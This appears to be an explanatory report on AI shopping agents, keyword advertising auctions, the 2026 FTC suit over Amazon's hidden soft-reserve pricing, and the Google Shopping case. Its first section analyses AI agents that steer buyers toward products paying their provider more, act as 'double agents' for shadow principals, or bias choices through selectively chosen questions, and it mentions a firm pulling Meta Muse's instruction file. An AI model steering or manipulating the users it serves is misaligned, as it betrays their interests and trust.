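# Market Design When AI Agents Broker Purchases Between Consumers and Sellers

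## How an AI agent brokers a purchase, and who can pay it

An AI shopping agent is software that searches for, chooses or buys products for a person. An AI shopping assistant is simpler and only recommends them. Both usually run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, so buyers can describe what they want in ordinary sentences. The company that builds and runs such a system, called the agent provider, stands between buyers and sellers, as estate agents, insurance brokers and search engines do, and can earn money from either side.

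AI-assisted shopping is still small but growing fast. According to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% on Cyber Monday 2026 from a year earlier, and those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits, compared with 17% more often the year before. This does not prove that AI caused the sales, because someone who asks a chatbot about televisions has often half decided to buy one. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain putting AI assistants at less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Wahba also reports that about 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction. Their caution seems reasonable, since when Visa sent 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance,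 only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

### From request to payment

OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) gives the example of a buyer who asks ChatGPT for the "best running shoes under $100". It announced a checkout inside the chat, which the company has since scaled back. Other agents follow roughly the same steps as ChatGPT.

The system extracts two constraints from the sentence, the kind of shoe and the price cap. It may ask a question, about terrain or the width of the buyer's foot. It then collects candidates from the open web, the provider's catalogue or both, removes those that do not match, ranks the rest and shows a handful. In OpenAI's design the results were organic, meaning no seller had paid for a position. Where several shops sold the same shoe, ChatGPT weighed availability, price, quality, whether the shop was the primary seller, and whether it had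 enabled OpenAI's checkout. The buyer tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, address and card. The shop's own systems accepted or declined the order, took the payment and arranged delivery, and the shop was responsible for returns.

In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for US subscribers to its Pro plan. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the buyer reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint check. The card network issues a token, a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card details. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the combination of hidden card details and a check on every purchase as a first. These measures protect the card but don't help the buyer choose, since a buyer who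 approves a $95 pair of shoes cannot tell from the approval screen that an equally good pair cost $70 elsewhere. OpenAI also expects that buyers will, over time, let the agent make purchases without reviewing each one, within limits on spending, category or period.

An agent can place an order with a shop in two ways. It can use a protocol, a shared technical standard that gives it access to the shop's checkout, or it can use the shop's ordinary web pages as a person would, filling the cart and typing in the address. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which covers orders on that fraud-prevention firm's own network of merchants, reports that 80% of agent-placed orders in the week of 23 November were made on shops' own pages, up from 15% in early September. Meta's agent Muse, which launched in September and uses shops' pages, accounted for 53% of agent orders in the last week of November, ahead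 of Grok with 19% and ChatGPT with 18%. The route probably also affects who can charge a fee, because a protocol gives the agent's provider and the shop an agreement to which they can attach one, and there is no such agreement when an agent just uses the website.

### The four parties

The buyer, the seller, the marketplace and the agent provider all influence which shoes the buyer gets. A marketplace is a site where many sellers offer goods and the operator decides how to rank and show them. Some purchases do not involve a marketplace, such as when the agent goes directly to a shoe brand's own shop. Card networks also take part, but they do not choose the shoes.

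*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how control over a purchase is divided. The platform controls the display, including the ranking and badges such as "Best Seller". Sellers control the text that the agent processes, such as descriptions, keywords and the prices they set up for comparison. The agent, acting for the consumer, makes or strongly influences the choice. Beyond the paper's division, the agent's provider controls the model, the instructions it runs on and the list of places it searches.

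One company can hold several of these roles. Amazon runs a marketplace, sells its own goods there, and offers Alexa for Shopping, an agent that compares products, fills carts and makes routine purchases.

### Four ways to earn

A provider can charge the buyer a subscription, charge the seller a commission (a fee for each completed sale), sell advertising, or sell its own goods. Each of these revenue sources could bias a different decision the agent makes.

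| How the provider earns | Who pays | Decision it could distort |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Buyer | How long the agent searches before it stops |
| Commission | Seller, per completed sale | Which sellers the agent considers, and whether it advises buying at all |
| Advertising | Seller, for a position, mention or click | Which products the buyer sees, and in what words |
| Sale of own goods | Buyer, through the price | Whether rivals' products appear on equal terms |

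A subscription comes closest to the buyer's interest, because the provider earns the same whichever shoe the buyer chooses. But it gives the provider a reason to limit the search, since each extra shop the agent visits uses more computing power while the fee stays the same. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey of what AI agents may do to markets, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect prices to rise with computing power only while more of it produces better results. Once the gains flatten out, they suggest, agents may be free and supported by advertising, like search engines and social media, or bundled with phones and delivery services.

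A provider paid by commission earns nothing when the best advice is to keep the old shoes for another year, or to buy from a shop that has no deal with the provider. If the commission is a percentage of the price, the provider also earns more when the shopper buys a more expensive pair. Charging every seller the same rate removes most of the incentive to favour one seller, but the provider still has just as much incentive to encourage a purchase.

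Ads on a search page have their own space, which the operator can label. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that this separation disappears in a conversation, where one model answers the question, picks the products and describes them. A paid placement, meaning a position, mention or recommendation that a seller has bought, can then be as subtle as a more favorable adjective.

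A provider that also runs a shop must decide how much its agent should search outside that shop. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a trade-off in which access to outside sellers improves the buyer's options but diverts purchases from the hosted products on which the platform earns commission. Self-preferencing means ranking or displaying one's own product or service better than comparable rivals, and it can happen without anyone paying for it.

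Providers combine these payment models and change them. OpenAI, for example, first charged merchants a fee on sales, later turned to labelled advertisements, and for now takes no cut of Wallet purchases.

### Whose agent is it?

Economists' standard framework for delegation is the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a homeowner, asks an agent, such as an estate agent, to act for them. The agent has its own goals, and the principal can observe only part of its work. No contract can cover every case, so the agent has room to serve its own interests.

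In that sense of the word, the agent in an AI purchase is the provider, the company that writes the software's instructions. Software does not enjoy being paid, as Shahidi and colleagues note, but the provider wants commissions.

Stocker and Lehr (2025) argue in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that the buyer appears to be an AI agent's only principal, but developers, platform operators and advertisers may also have shaped its aims. They call these parties "shadow principals", and they borrow the phrase "double agents" for systems that serve the user while quietly favouring someone else. They worry most that users cannot see this influence and so cannot correct for it, for example by switching to another system or customising the one they have. They concede that search engines and social media raised similar problems, but they think people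 work more closely with AI agents. They also argue that the better an agent serves its user, the more the user trusts it, and the more damage it can do if it acts against the user's interests. The essay is theoretical and contains no measurements of how often any of this happens.

### When steering pays

Steering means guiding a buyer towards the option that pays the intermediary more when another would suit the buyer better. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show when steering is worthwhile for a provider.

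Product A leaves the buyer $30 better off, in the sense that the shoes are worth $30 more to them than the price, and pays the provider $1. Product B leaves the buyer $20 better off and pays the provider $6. By recommending B the provider earns an extra $5 and the buyer loses $10. Against the $5 stands the risk that the buyer notices and takes future business elsewhere. The provider gains from steering if

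extra profit now > chance of being noticed × future profit lost.

Suppose steering earns the provider $5 and has a 5% chance of being noticed. The provider breaks even when $100 of future profit is at stake, because the expected loss is then 0.05 × $100 = $5. If $80 is at stake, the expected loss is $4 and the provider steers. If $120 is at stake, the expected loss is $6 and it does not.

Product B is a decent shoe. The buyer still gains $20 and may well be pleased, which is one reason the chance of being noticed can be so low. No one at the provider needs to intend harm. A team that tunes its rankings for revenue per conversation will drift towards B because B earns the provider more.

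Buyers are more likely to notice steering when a recommendation is easy to check. Anyone can look up the price of a named shoe model in a minute. Insurance policies are much harder to compare, as are mattresses that every shop sells under a different name. Conversation makes checking harder still, because the assistant can steer the buyer before it ranks any products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a platform that influences the choice only through the question it asks. For example, if the sponsored shoe has excellent cushioning, the assistant might ask how much cushioning the buyer wants, even though the buyer cares more about width. The buyer answers truthfully and the assistant ranks the shoes accurately by that answer, so the sponsored shoe comes first. The paper tests the idea on synthetic shoppers and makes no claim about real ones, but it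 shows why an honest ranking step is not enough to prevent steering.

A provider that steers buyers risks more future profit when they use the agent often and can switch easily. It has more to lose from driving away a buyer who orders groceries every week and can move to a rival in two taps than one who wants one sofa a decade. But repeat use can also reduce this risk, because an agent's memory of its user may become a form of lock-in, as Stocker and Lehr warn. The provider loses little if a buyer notices the steering but stays to avoid starting again with another agent.

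The calculation covers one buyer at a time, so it probably understates the risk to a large provider. A journalist or researcher can send an agent the same request a thousand times and publish the pattern, so that customers learn of it all at once. Legal penalties also add to the loss. A rule that made the provider's payment the same for every product would remove the extra $5 from the left-hand side of the condition.

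### Rented agents and agents the buyer brings

Shahidi and colleagues sort agents by who supplies them and by whether they are generalists or specialists in one field, such as tax or travel. A "bowling-shoe" agent is supplied by the platform where the buyer is shopping, like rented shoes at a bowling alley. A "bring-your-own" agent travels with the buyer from site to site. The bowling-shoe agent needs no setup and can use the platform's own data and tools, but it may steer the buyer, may favour the platform's products, and tends to lock the buyer in. The bring-your-own agent can compare across shops and keeps the buyer's preferences in one place, but a platform can slow it down or block it. United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets. Amazon keeps outside agents from buying on its site and has defended that policy in court against the AI company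 Perplexity.

It is unclear which kind will win. Shahidi told LaMontagne in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that the technology could support either, and that firms and regulators are deciding the outcome now through the access they grant and protect.

The chapter credits the agent that the buyer brings with strong alignment to the user, and here it seems too generous. Almost nobody builds their own agent, as the chapter itself acknowledges. The buyer who brings ChatGPT to a shoe shop has escaped the shop's interests and taken on OpenAI's. Whether that is an improvement depends on how OpenAI earns its money. (One of the five economists, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has a stake in the question. The chapter states that the views are the authors' own.)

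Shahidi and colleagues expect large market-wide gains from lower search costs, the time and effort of finding and comparing offers. They expect sellers who profit from buyers' mistakes to lose income, for example when customers choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones. Producers would get a clearer signal of what people want.

They describe two frictions that work against this. One is congestion, which occurs when an action takes so little effort that too many people take it, as employers have found with floods of AI-written job applications. The other is price obfuscation, in which sellers respond to better comparison by making prices harder to compare. The internet is a reason for caution, since many economists expected it to eliminate price differences between sellers and it largely did not. The chapter leaves the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.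 It predicts that rational agents will mostly ignore nudges and puffery, whereas *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* holds that AI agents' biases are far easier to exploit than people's.

### Three questions for any broker

Arrangements for brokering a purchase differ in who decides the ranking, who pays, and what keeps the ranking honest. Muse, the agent behind most of the orders that Forter counted in late November, shows how such an arrangement works in practice.

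*Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes an instruction file that Profound, a marketing-software company, says it pulled from Muse in September 2026. The file may have changed since. It instructs Muse to save the shopper money, drop listings priced far above or below the normal range for the category, and fill the top five places with well-known merchants. By default, Muse's browser checks no more than three shops per request. A new brand selling a good running shoe for $35 could therefore be left out of the results even if no rival had paid for placement. An economist at Profound thinks cost explains part of the pattern, since searching Meta's own catalogue, which supplied about 95% of the candidates in a small test, costs less than searching the web. Shoppers can buy only items from that catalogue inside the chat.

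Meta plans to soon charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). Sunny K S reports in *Meta's Muse AI* that most users would pay nothing, and that people who want more capable models or more usage could subscribe. Meta would then write the ranking rules, own the catalogue and collect a fee on the sale.

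It is harder to say what would keep such a ranking unbiased. According to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026), Meta promised at the launch to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising, but a commission is not an advertisement. Buyers can switch to ChatGPT or Grok, though they have little reason to if they never learn which shops Muse skipped. Profound, which sells software that tracks how AI agents treat brands, found the instruction file because it went looking for it.

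## Keyword advertising auctions, and the 2026 suit over Amazon's

Search engines were selling places in ranked lists long before Muse or ChatGPT recommended products. When a shopper types "running shoes" into Google or Amazon, the results mix organic listings with labelled advertisements, and sellers compete for the advertising places in an auction that takes a fraction of a second. Economists have studied these keyword auctions for about two decades, and can say fairly precisely when bidders have a reason to bid honestly and when the resulting order helps the person searching. Their theory also explains what is at stake in a lawsuit that US regulators brought against Amazon in August 2026 over an undisclosed change to how it priced clicks.

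### Bids, quality scores and the price of a click

An advertiser chooses keywords and, for each one, states the most it will pay for a click. It pays only when a shopper clicks the advertisement. Higher positions attract more clicks, mainly because people start at the top and many stop early, so advertisers bid more for those positions.

GoTo, a search company that later became Overture, introduced this way of selling advertisements in 1997 and charged each advertiser its own bid. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) shows why that was unstable. Suppose a click is worth $10, $4 and $2 to three advertisers, and two positions attract 200 and 100 clicks an hour. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01, just enough to shut out the $2 advertiser. The $10 advertiser then needs to bid only $2.02 for the top position. The $4 advertiser bids $2.03,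 and the two keep outbidding each other by a cent. At about $3, the $4 advertiser is better off giving up the top position and returning to $2.01. The $10 advertiser then drops to $2.02, and the cycle starts again. Advertisers wrote software to revise their bids, and those with the fastest software got the best prices.

In 2002, Google adopted a different rule, the generalized second-price auction (GSP), in which each winner pays per click roughly the next bid below its own. An advertiser that holds a position can no longer save money by lowering its bid by a cent, because its own bid does not set its price.

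Search engines usually rank by more than the bid, because an advertisement that nobody clicks earns them nothing. They multiply each bid by a quality score, which in its simplest form is the estimated chance that a viewer will click on the advertisement. Suppose one shoe brand bids $10 and 1% of viewers click, while another bids $4 and 5% click. Showing the first advertisement is worth 10 cents to the search engine and showing the second is worth 20 cents, so the $4 bid wins. The winner pays $2 per click, the lowest bid that would have kept it in front, since 5% of $2 is 10 cents. Real scores include other factors, and search engines keep the formulas secret, so they control a number that can affect the result as much as any bid.

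### Why bidders in a GSP auction do not tell the truth

The table compares what the three advertisers from the earlier example would pay under GSP and under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. The comparison assumes that the advertisers have equal quality scores and that each bids exactly what a click is worth to it.

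| Position | Clicks | Winner's value per click | GSP payment | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 200 | $10 | $4 × 200 = $800 | $600 |
| Second | 100 | $4 | $2 × 100 = $200 | $200 |

The $600 is what the other advertisers would gain if the $10 advertiser left the auction. The $4 advertiser would move up and get 200 clicks instead of 100, which is worth another $400 to it. The $2 advertiser would get 100 clicks instead of none, worth $200. If the $4 advertiser left instead, the only gain would be the $2 advertiser's $200.

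VCG is incentive compatible, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting its value. GSP is the same as VCG when only one position is sold. With several positions, a GSP bidder can sometimes gain by bidding below its value to get a lower, cheaper position.

Suppose the two positions attract 200 and 199 clicks. If the $10 advertiser bids its true value of $10, it takes the top position at $4 a click and makes ($10 − $4) × 200 = $1,200. If it bids $3 instead, it takes second place at $2 a click and makes ($10 − $2) × 199 = $1,592, which is $392 more. Under VCG, it would pay a total of $402 for the top position, which is the $4 that the $4 advertiser loses on one click plus the $398 that the $2 advertiser loses on 199 clicks. Its profit would be $1,598, so it would have no reason to bid low.

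### Where the bids settle

Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, and separately Varian (2007) in *Position Auctions*, worked out where GSP bids should settle when everyone bids strategically. Both look for an equilibrium, a set of bids in which no advertiser gains by changing only its own bid, and add a further condition. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz require that no advertiser would want to trade places with the one directly above it and pay that advertiser's price, and they call such an equilibrium "locally envy-free". They justify the condition by pointing out that an advertiser can raise its bid to make the rival above it pay more, without paying more itself, until the rival would prefer the lower position.

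In the first example, with 200 and 100 clicks, the $4 advertiser makes ($4 − $2) × 100 = $200 in second place. It would make the same amount in first place at $3 per click, ($4 − $3) × 200 = $200, so it wouldn't gain by moving up at that price or higher. If it bids $3, the top advertiser pays $600 and the second pays $200, which are the VCG payments. It could also bid as much as $4, its full value per click. At that bid, the top advertiser would pay $800 and still prefer first place.

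Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz prove that this holds in general. One locally envy-free equilibrium gives every advertiser the same position and payment as VCG, and every other one brings the search engine at least as much money. Advertisers also end up in order of what a click is worth to them. The paper then asks how advertisers who don't know each other's values could get there, and models the process as a rising-price auction in which bidders drop out one by one. That auction has a single equilibrium of the natural kind, and it again gives each advertiser its VCG payoff. Varian derives the same lower bound on prices, adds an upper one, and finds that small adjustments are enough to make real Google bids fit the model. (Varian worked for Google.)

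So GSP can produce a sensible order without honest bidding. But the advertisers in these models all know how the auctioneer sets the price.

### When the order helps the person searching

Both papers take the number of clicks on each position as given and don't model why people click. *Position Auctions with Consumer Search* (Athey and Ellison, 2011) models the searchers as well. Each searcher has a need, and each visit to a site takes some effort. Firms differ in their chance of meeting the need, and each firm knows only its own chance. All firms earn the same amount from a customer they satisfy.

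A firm that is more likely to satisfy visitors expects to earn more from each click, so it bids more. The auction therefore lists firms from most to least likely to help, without the search engine having to find out how likely each one is. Searchers who understand this start at the top. Each disappointing visit makes them more pessimistic about the rest of the list, and they stop when the next site no longer seems worth the effort.

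Suppose three shoe shops have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of stocking what a shopper wants, and the shopper is willing to visit all three. The chance of success is about 75% in any order, but the shopper makes 1.68 visits on average going from the likeliest shop to the least likely, and 2.53 in the reverse order.

In Athey and Ellison's model, a reserve price, the lowest price at which the auctioneer will sell, can also benefit both searchers and the search engine. Firms that satisfy almost no searchers cannot afford the minimum and drop out, which spares searchers some wasted visits.

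The assumption that all firms earn the same from a satisfied customer is important, because without it the highest bidder may not be the best shop. If the shop with the 60% chance earns $10 on a sale, a click is worth $6 to it. If the shop with the 10% chance earns $80, a click is worth $8 to it, and it takes the top place. A shopper who reads the list as a guide to quality then starts with the worst shop. Shoppers who understand that margins differ can discount the order, but those who mistake the top advertisement for the search engine's own recommendation will go on trusting it.

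Quality scores can correct part of this, since people stop clicking on shops that never have what they want. But a score built on clicks measures how attractive the advertisement is, and an advertiser can raise it by making the advertisement vaguer. Suppose the brand above, which won with a 5% click rate and paid $2 a click, doubles its click rate to 10% this way. Its price falls to $1 a click, so it still pays 10 cents per viewer, while shoppers make twice as many visits and the extra visits produce no sales.

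### What Amazon told its advertisers

On 31 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, sued Amazon in a federal court in Seattle, together with 22 states. The suit relies on consumer protection law and concerns how Amazon described its advertising auctions. The FTC also has a separate monopoly case against Amazon, due for trial in 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides are disputing the date.

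Sellers bid in Amazon's keyword auctions to appear alongside the results when a shopper searches its store. The largest ad format, Sponsored Products, promotes individual items. The FTC alleges that for years Amazon told advertisers it ran second-price auctions, in which the winner pays "one cent more than the next highest bidder". In *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges*, Morton describes an example from Amazon's training materials in which three sellers bid $0.75, $0.60 and $0.45, and the highest bidder wins and pays about $0.61.

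The trade publication PPC Land gives the fullest account of the 181-page complaint. According to that account, the one-cent explanation dates back to at least 2014 and appeared in places including training courses, webinars, and sales presentations to companies such as Sony and Samsung. In February 2024 the chief executive of one advertiser asked the head of Amazon Ads whether bidding $5 on a keyword where competitors bid between $1.50 and $2 would cost $5. The reply was that the price generally depends on the next bid down. The advertiser wrote back that it had therefore bid $5 on every keyword. Seven agencies in Amazon's partner network had also published the one-cent rule as advice to their clients.

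### The soft reserve

An ordinary reserve price, or hard reserve, is a minimum bid. With bids of $15 and $12 and a hard reserve of $14, the winner pays $14. If the top bid is $13, the place goes unsold, and this risk limits how high the auctioneer can sensibly set the reserve.

A "soft" reserve removes that risk. PPC Land sets out the two stages that the plaintiffs take from Amazon's internal documents. Amazon first runs a GSP auction, ranking advertisers by bid and relevance and computing the price that the auction produces. It then calculates a soft reserve and applies it to the winner, with the winner's own bid as the only ceiling. As a formula:

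price = the lower of (the winner's bid) and (the higher of the GSP price and the soft reserve).

With bids of $15 and $12 and equal relevance, the winner pays the following.

| Soft reserve | Price per click | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12.01 | One cent above the runner-up |
| $10 | $12.01 | The auction price is already higher |
| $14 | $14.00 | The soft reserve replaces the auction price |
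| $18 | $15.00 | The winner's own bid caps the price |

Amazon describes the rule slightly differently in its public reply to the suit. It says that a winner who bids above the soft reserve pays the soft reserve, and a winner who bids below it pays its own bid. This description doesn't mention the runner-up's bid, although Amazon still calls the auction a form of second-price auction. Read literally, it would make the price in the second row $10.

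Knowing the rule changes the best bid. Suppose a click is worth $15 to the $15 bidder. In the auction Amazon described, it can safely bid $15, pay $12.01 and gain $2.99. The same bid gains it nothing with a soft reserve of $18, and $1 with a soft reserve of $14. In both cases, a bid of $12.01 would still win and gain it $2.99. But the bidder does not know the runner-up's bid, so it has to guess how far to lower its own and will sometimes lose. This is called bid shading, and it is routine in first-price auctions, where winners pay what they bid.

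The auctioneer gains almost entirely because bidders do not know the real pricing rule. In a simple example, two advertisers compete for one position, and a click is equally likely to be worth any amount between $0 and $15 to each of them. In a second-price auction, both bid their true value and the winner pays $5 on average. In an announced first-price auction, each does best to bid half its value, and the winner again pays $5 on average. Economists call this revenue equivalence. If the auctioneer announces a second-price auction but charges the winner its full bid, it collects $10 on average. Revenue equivalence depends on simplifying assumptions that Amazon's auctions do not meet, since advertisers there differ from one another, meet repeatedly and compete for several places at once. The doubling therefore illustrates the effect but does not estimate Amazon's gain.

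The FTC says that bidders in second-price auctions bid close to their true value. This is only roughly right for GSP, as the example with 200 and 199 clicks shows. A GSP bidder bids low to move to a cheaper position. A lower bid can reduce the price of the position the bidder already holds only if there is a soft reserve above the auction price.

### How often advertisers paid their full bid

Amazon began using soft reserves for Sponsored Brands in 2018 and for Sponsored Products in mid-2019, according to the complaint as PPC Land reports it. The plaintiffs measure the effect by the share of clicks on which the advertiser paid exactly its own bid. For Sponsored Products, that share was 4% over five weeks in autumn 2020, between 30% and 40% in 2021, 70% in 2022 and 79.1% in 2024. One set of internal reports from October and November 2023 puts it between 52% and 64%, so the rise may have been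 less steady than the annual figures suggest. According to an internal plan from the time of the 79.1% figure, prices could not grow much further unless Amazon could nudge advertisers to bid more.

The plaintiffs quote damaging internal language. The executive in charge of Amazon Ads called the price a "proxy 2nd price that we calculate", and another document refers to an "invented auction participant". The FTC likens this to shill bidding, in which an auctioneer plants a fake bidder to push up the price. PPC Land reports that in 2024 staff were told to avoid the word "surcharge", and the auction team asked ChatGPT for alternatives. They settled on "performance premium".

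Advertisers could not easily check the prices they were charged. Amazon reports average costs over many clicks, not the price of each, and its automatic bidding tools change advertisers' bids, so an advertiser may not know what it bid in a given auction. William Vickrey, the V in VCG, warned in 1961 that sealed second-price auctions were open to this abuse and recommended showing the winner the second-highest bid, which Amazon does not do.

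In December 2021 the auction team in effect removed a limit on the surcharge for each click. Prices jumped, and more than twenty agencies and advertisers complained, some saying that the pricing looked close to first-price. Amazon told them that shopper activity around Black Friday and Cyber Monday was the cause. According to Morton, the team concluded that large increases were safest during busy shopping periods, when advertisers would blame their competitors. In late November 2024, when advertising revenue was behind plan, the team raised reserve prices gradually in the run-up to Cyber Monday. An employee later summarised the decision in a chat as "wait we need money".

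The estimate of the total is harder to assess. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales* (2026) puts the surcharges at more than $20 billion. Amazon earns over $68 billion a year from advertising. The FTC's announcement says only "tens of billions". Neither figure can be derived from the share of clicks charged at the full bid, because an advertiser that bids $2.00 and pays $2.00 has lost one cent if the auction price was $1.99 and a dollar if it was $1.00. Checking the total would require the average gap between the auction price and the final price, which the version of the complaint filed in August left out.

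### Amazon's defence

Amazon does not deny using soft reserves. It says that machine-learning models, in use across its store by 2019, gave more weight to an ad's relevance and less to its bid, so relevant ads began winning with much lower bids. It says this pushed auction prices below what it considered the ad slots to be worth, and that soft reserves were meant to make up the difference. It also argues that such reserves are common in the industry and that no advertiser ever pays more than its bid.

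According to Amazon, the average price of a click on a Sponsored Products search advertisement stayed flat from 2019 to 2024 after inflation, and the rate at which clicks led to sales rose by 24% between 2021 and 2025. Amazon also says that about 92% of the advertisements it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid, and that the average winner ranked about 128th by bid. It estimates that ranking by relevance as well as bid saved advertisers over $8 billion from 2021 to 2025.

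PPC Land points out that that estimate uses a different comparison from the one in the lawsuit. Amazon compares its auction with a hypothetical one that ranks by bid alone. The plaintiffs compare the price Amazon charged with the price the same auction had computed before the soft reserve. Both calculations could be correct, but only the second concerns the price that Amazon's training materials described.

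The flat price per click is a better argument that shoppers were not harmed. If a click costs the same and leads to a sale 24% more often, the advertising cost of each sale falls by about a fifth, which is hard to reconcile with the FTC's claim that the surcharges were largely passed on to consumers. The flat price does not show that advertisers paid a fair price, because the cost might have fallen further without the surcharge. Amazon also says that average winning bids fell by 50% over roughly the same years, though it gives the end date as 2024 in one place and 2025 in another. If bids halved while prices held steady, the price of a click as a share of the winning bid must have about doubled, which is what the plaintiffs say happened.

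Amazon's other main argument is that auction descriptions do not matter, because advertisers adjust their bids to results. The evidence is mixed. When one advertiser stopped bidding on certain keywords, competitors' average bids on them fell from $15.96 to $2.74. Bidders who trusted a second-price rule would have had little reason to cut their bids that much, so at least these competitors seem to have been watching prices. Amazon also reports no change in advertisers' spending after wide press coverage of its auctions. Its finding that 80% of bid changes came within a day of an earlier change is weaker evidence, because it leaves out advertisers that set a bid once and never change it.

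The plaintiffs quote a 2023 document according to which many advertisers set bids of $100 or even $1,000, trusting that Amazon did not run a first-price auction. Morton reports that Amazon raised the surcharge limit in an experiment that year, saw no significant change in bids or budgets, and made the higher limit permanent. When a large advertising exchange where Amazon was a buyer moved to first-price auctions, Amazon immediately began shading its bids. Amazon objects that nobody can predict its reserves, which change in real time, but a bidder can shade without predicting them if it knows that its own bid often sets the price.

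On the deception claim, Amazon says that its campaign-building tool has described the bid as a maximum since 2018, and that the FTC relies on a few outdated materials. Three of the training courses had 1,849 enrolments between them. Amazon's defence seems at odds with the 2024 email from the head of Amazon Ads. A bid could also be a true maximum even if the one-cent rule is false, and an advertiser told both would reasonably believe both.

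### What the suit could change

The plaintiffs want a permanent injunction, and the states also want restitution, civil penalties and the surrender of profits. In early November 2026 they filed a less redacted complaint. According to Newsroom America's *FTC and 22 States Reveal Unredacted Details in Amazon Ads Auction-Rigging Case* (2026), the FTC says the new material concerns Amazon's manipulation of auction results to meet financial targets. Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%* reports an allegation that Amazon secretly raised prices by as much as 250% to bring in another $87 million worldwide. The case is at an early stage, and the court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

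Amazon has already disclosed part of the rule. It first mentioned reserve pricing on a support page in October 2025, and since March 2026 it has stated there that the price may exceed the runner-up's bid. A court could require more disclosure. In September 2025 a federal court ordered Google to disclose material changes to its advertising auctions, after finding that Google had raised prices in steps small enough for advertisers to mistake for ordinary fluctuation. Disclosure would let advertisers shade their bids, meaning bid less than a click is worth to them. Showing the winner the second-highest bid, as Vickrey proposed, would go further, because advertisers could check each price.

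Shoppers would notice little difference. According to an internal Amazon document that Morton quotes, reserve prices change what advertisers pay but not which advertisements appear. The surcharge could still affect shoppers indirectly if sellers raised their prices to cover it, or if sellers with thin margins stopped advertising. But a soft reserve does not steer shoppers, because the same advertisement would have been at the top without it. Whether that advertisement deserves the place depends on the relevance score, which the suit does not challenge.

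### What a top position is worth when software does the reading

The analysis so far assumes that a person reads the list from the top and gets tired. An AI shopping agent can read the whole list at once before buying one item, which changes what sellers are bidding for.

In the example with 200 and 199 clicks, the lowest locally envy-free price for the top position is $2.01 a click, compared with $2.00 for the second. When two positions bring almost the same traffic, advertisers will pay very little extra for the higher one. If an agent weighed every listing equally, order would be worth nothing, and sellers would pay only to be on the list.

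More generally, a top position is worth the seller's profit on a sale multiplied by how much the position raises its chance of selection. If a shoe shop makes $20 on a pair, and an agent picks its listing 30% of the time from the top and 20% of the time from further down, the top place is worth $2 per request. If the agent ignores order, the top place is worth nothing, unless there is a cut-off. Under a limit like Muse's default of three shops per request, third place could be worth a great deal and fourth place nothing. Experiments in simulated shops have measured how far agents ignore order and how they treat a "sponsored" label.

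Paying by the click also makes less sense when agents do the shopping. If an agent opens twenty sponsored product pages and buys one pair of shoes, twenty sellers pay for a click and nineteen of them get no sale. If it reads the listings without opening any, no seller pays. Sellers would lower their bids in the first case and the marketplace would lose its income from clicks in the second, so both have a reason to move towards commissions on completed sales or payments for influence over the text of the agent's answer. Researchers have already proposed auctions for that influence.

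In Athey and Ellison's model, searchers follow the ranking because each visit takes effort. An agent that can visit sellers with almost no effort needs the ranking much less. The bids could still be informative, since a seller knows things about its goods that the product page omits, such as how many customers return them. But a high bid may equally reflect a high margin, and an agent that cannot tell the two apart does better to ignore the ranking and compare the products.

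Whether a shopping agent ignores the ad ranking is partly a business decision. Amazon runs the advertising auction, scores each ad's relevance, and supplies Alexa for Shopping, an agent that can read the results. A company in that position can choose how much weight its agent gives to sponsored placements, which affects how much sellers will pay for them.

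## Google Shopping: a search engine that favoured its own service

The European Commission's case against Google was about which services could get a prominent place, whereas the suit against Amazon is about what sellers paid for advertising places. In 2017 the Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in its search results. Google challenged the decision in two courts and lost its final appeal in September 2024, almost 14 years after the Commission opened the case.

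### A box at the top, and rivals on page four

A comparison shopping service collects offers from online shops but sells nothing itself. Someone who wants running shoes can use it to see which shops sell a given pair and at what price. Google entered this market in Europe in 2004 with a service called Froogle, which did badly. Google staff wrote in an internal document in 2006 that "Froogle simply doesn't work".

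In January 2008, Google began to promote its own comparison shopping service on its main results page, starting in Germany and the UK. *Antitrust* (2017), the European Commission's press release on the fine, reports that Google showed its own comparison results at or near the top of the page, in a box with pictures and prices. Rival services could appear only as ordinary blue links, and Google's ranking algorithms contained criteria that demoted those links. The algorithms did not apply to the box. By November 2013, Google was doing this in 13 countries.

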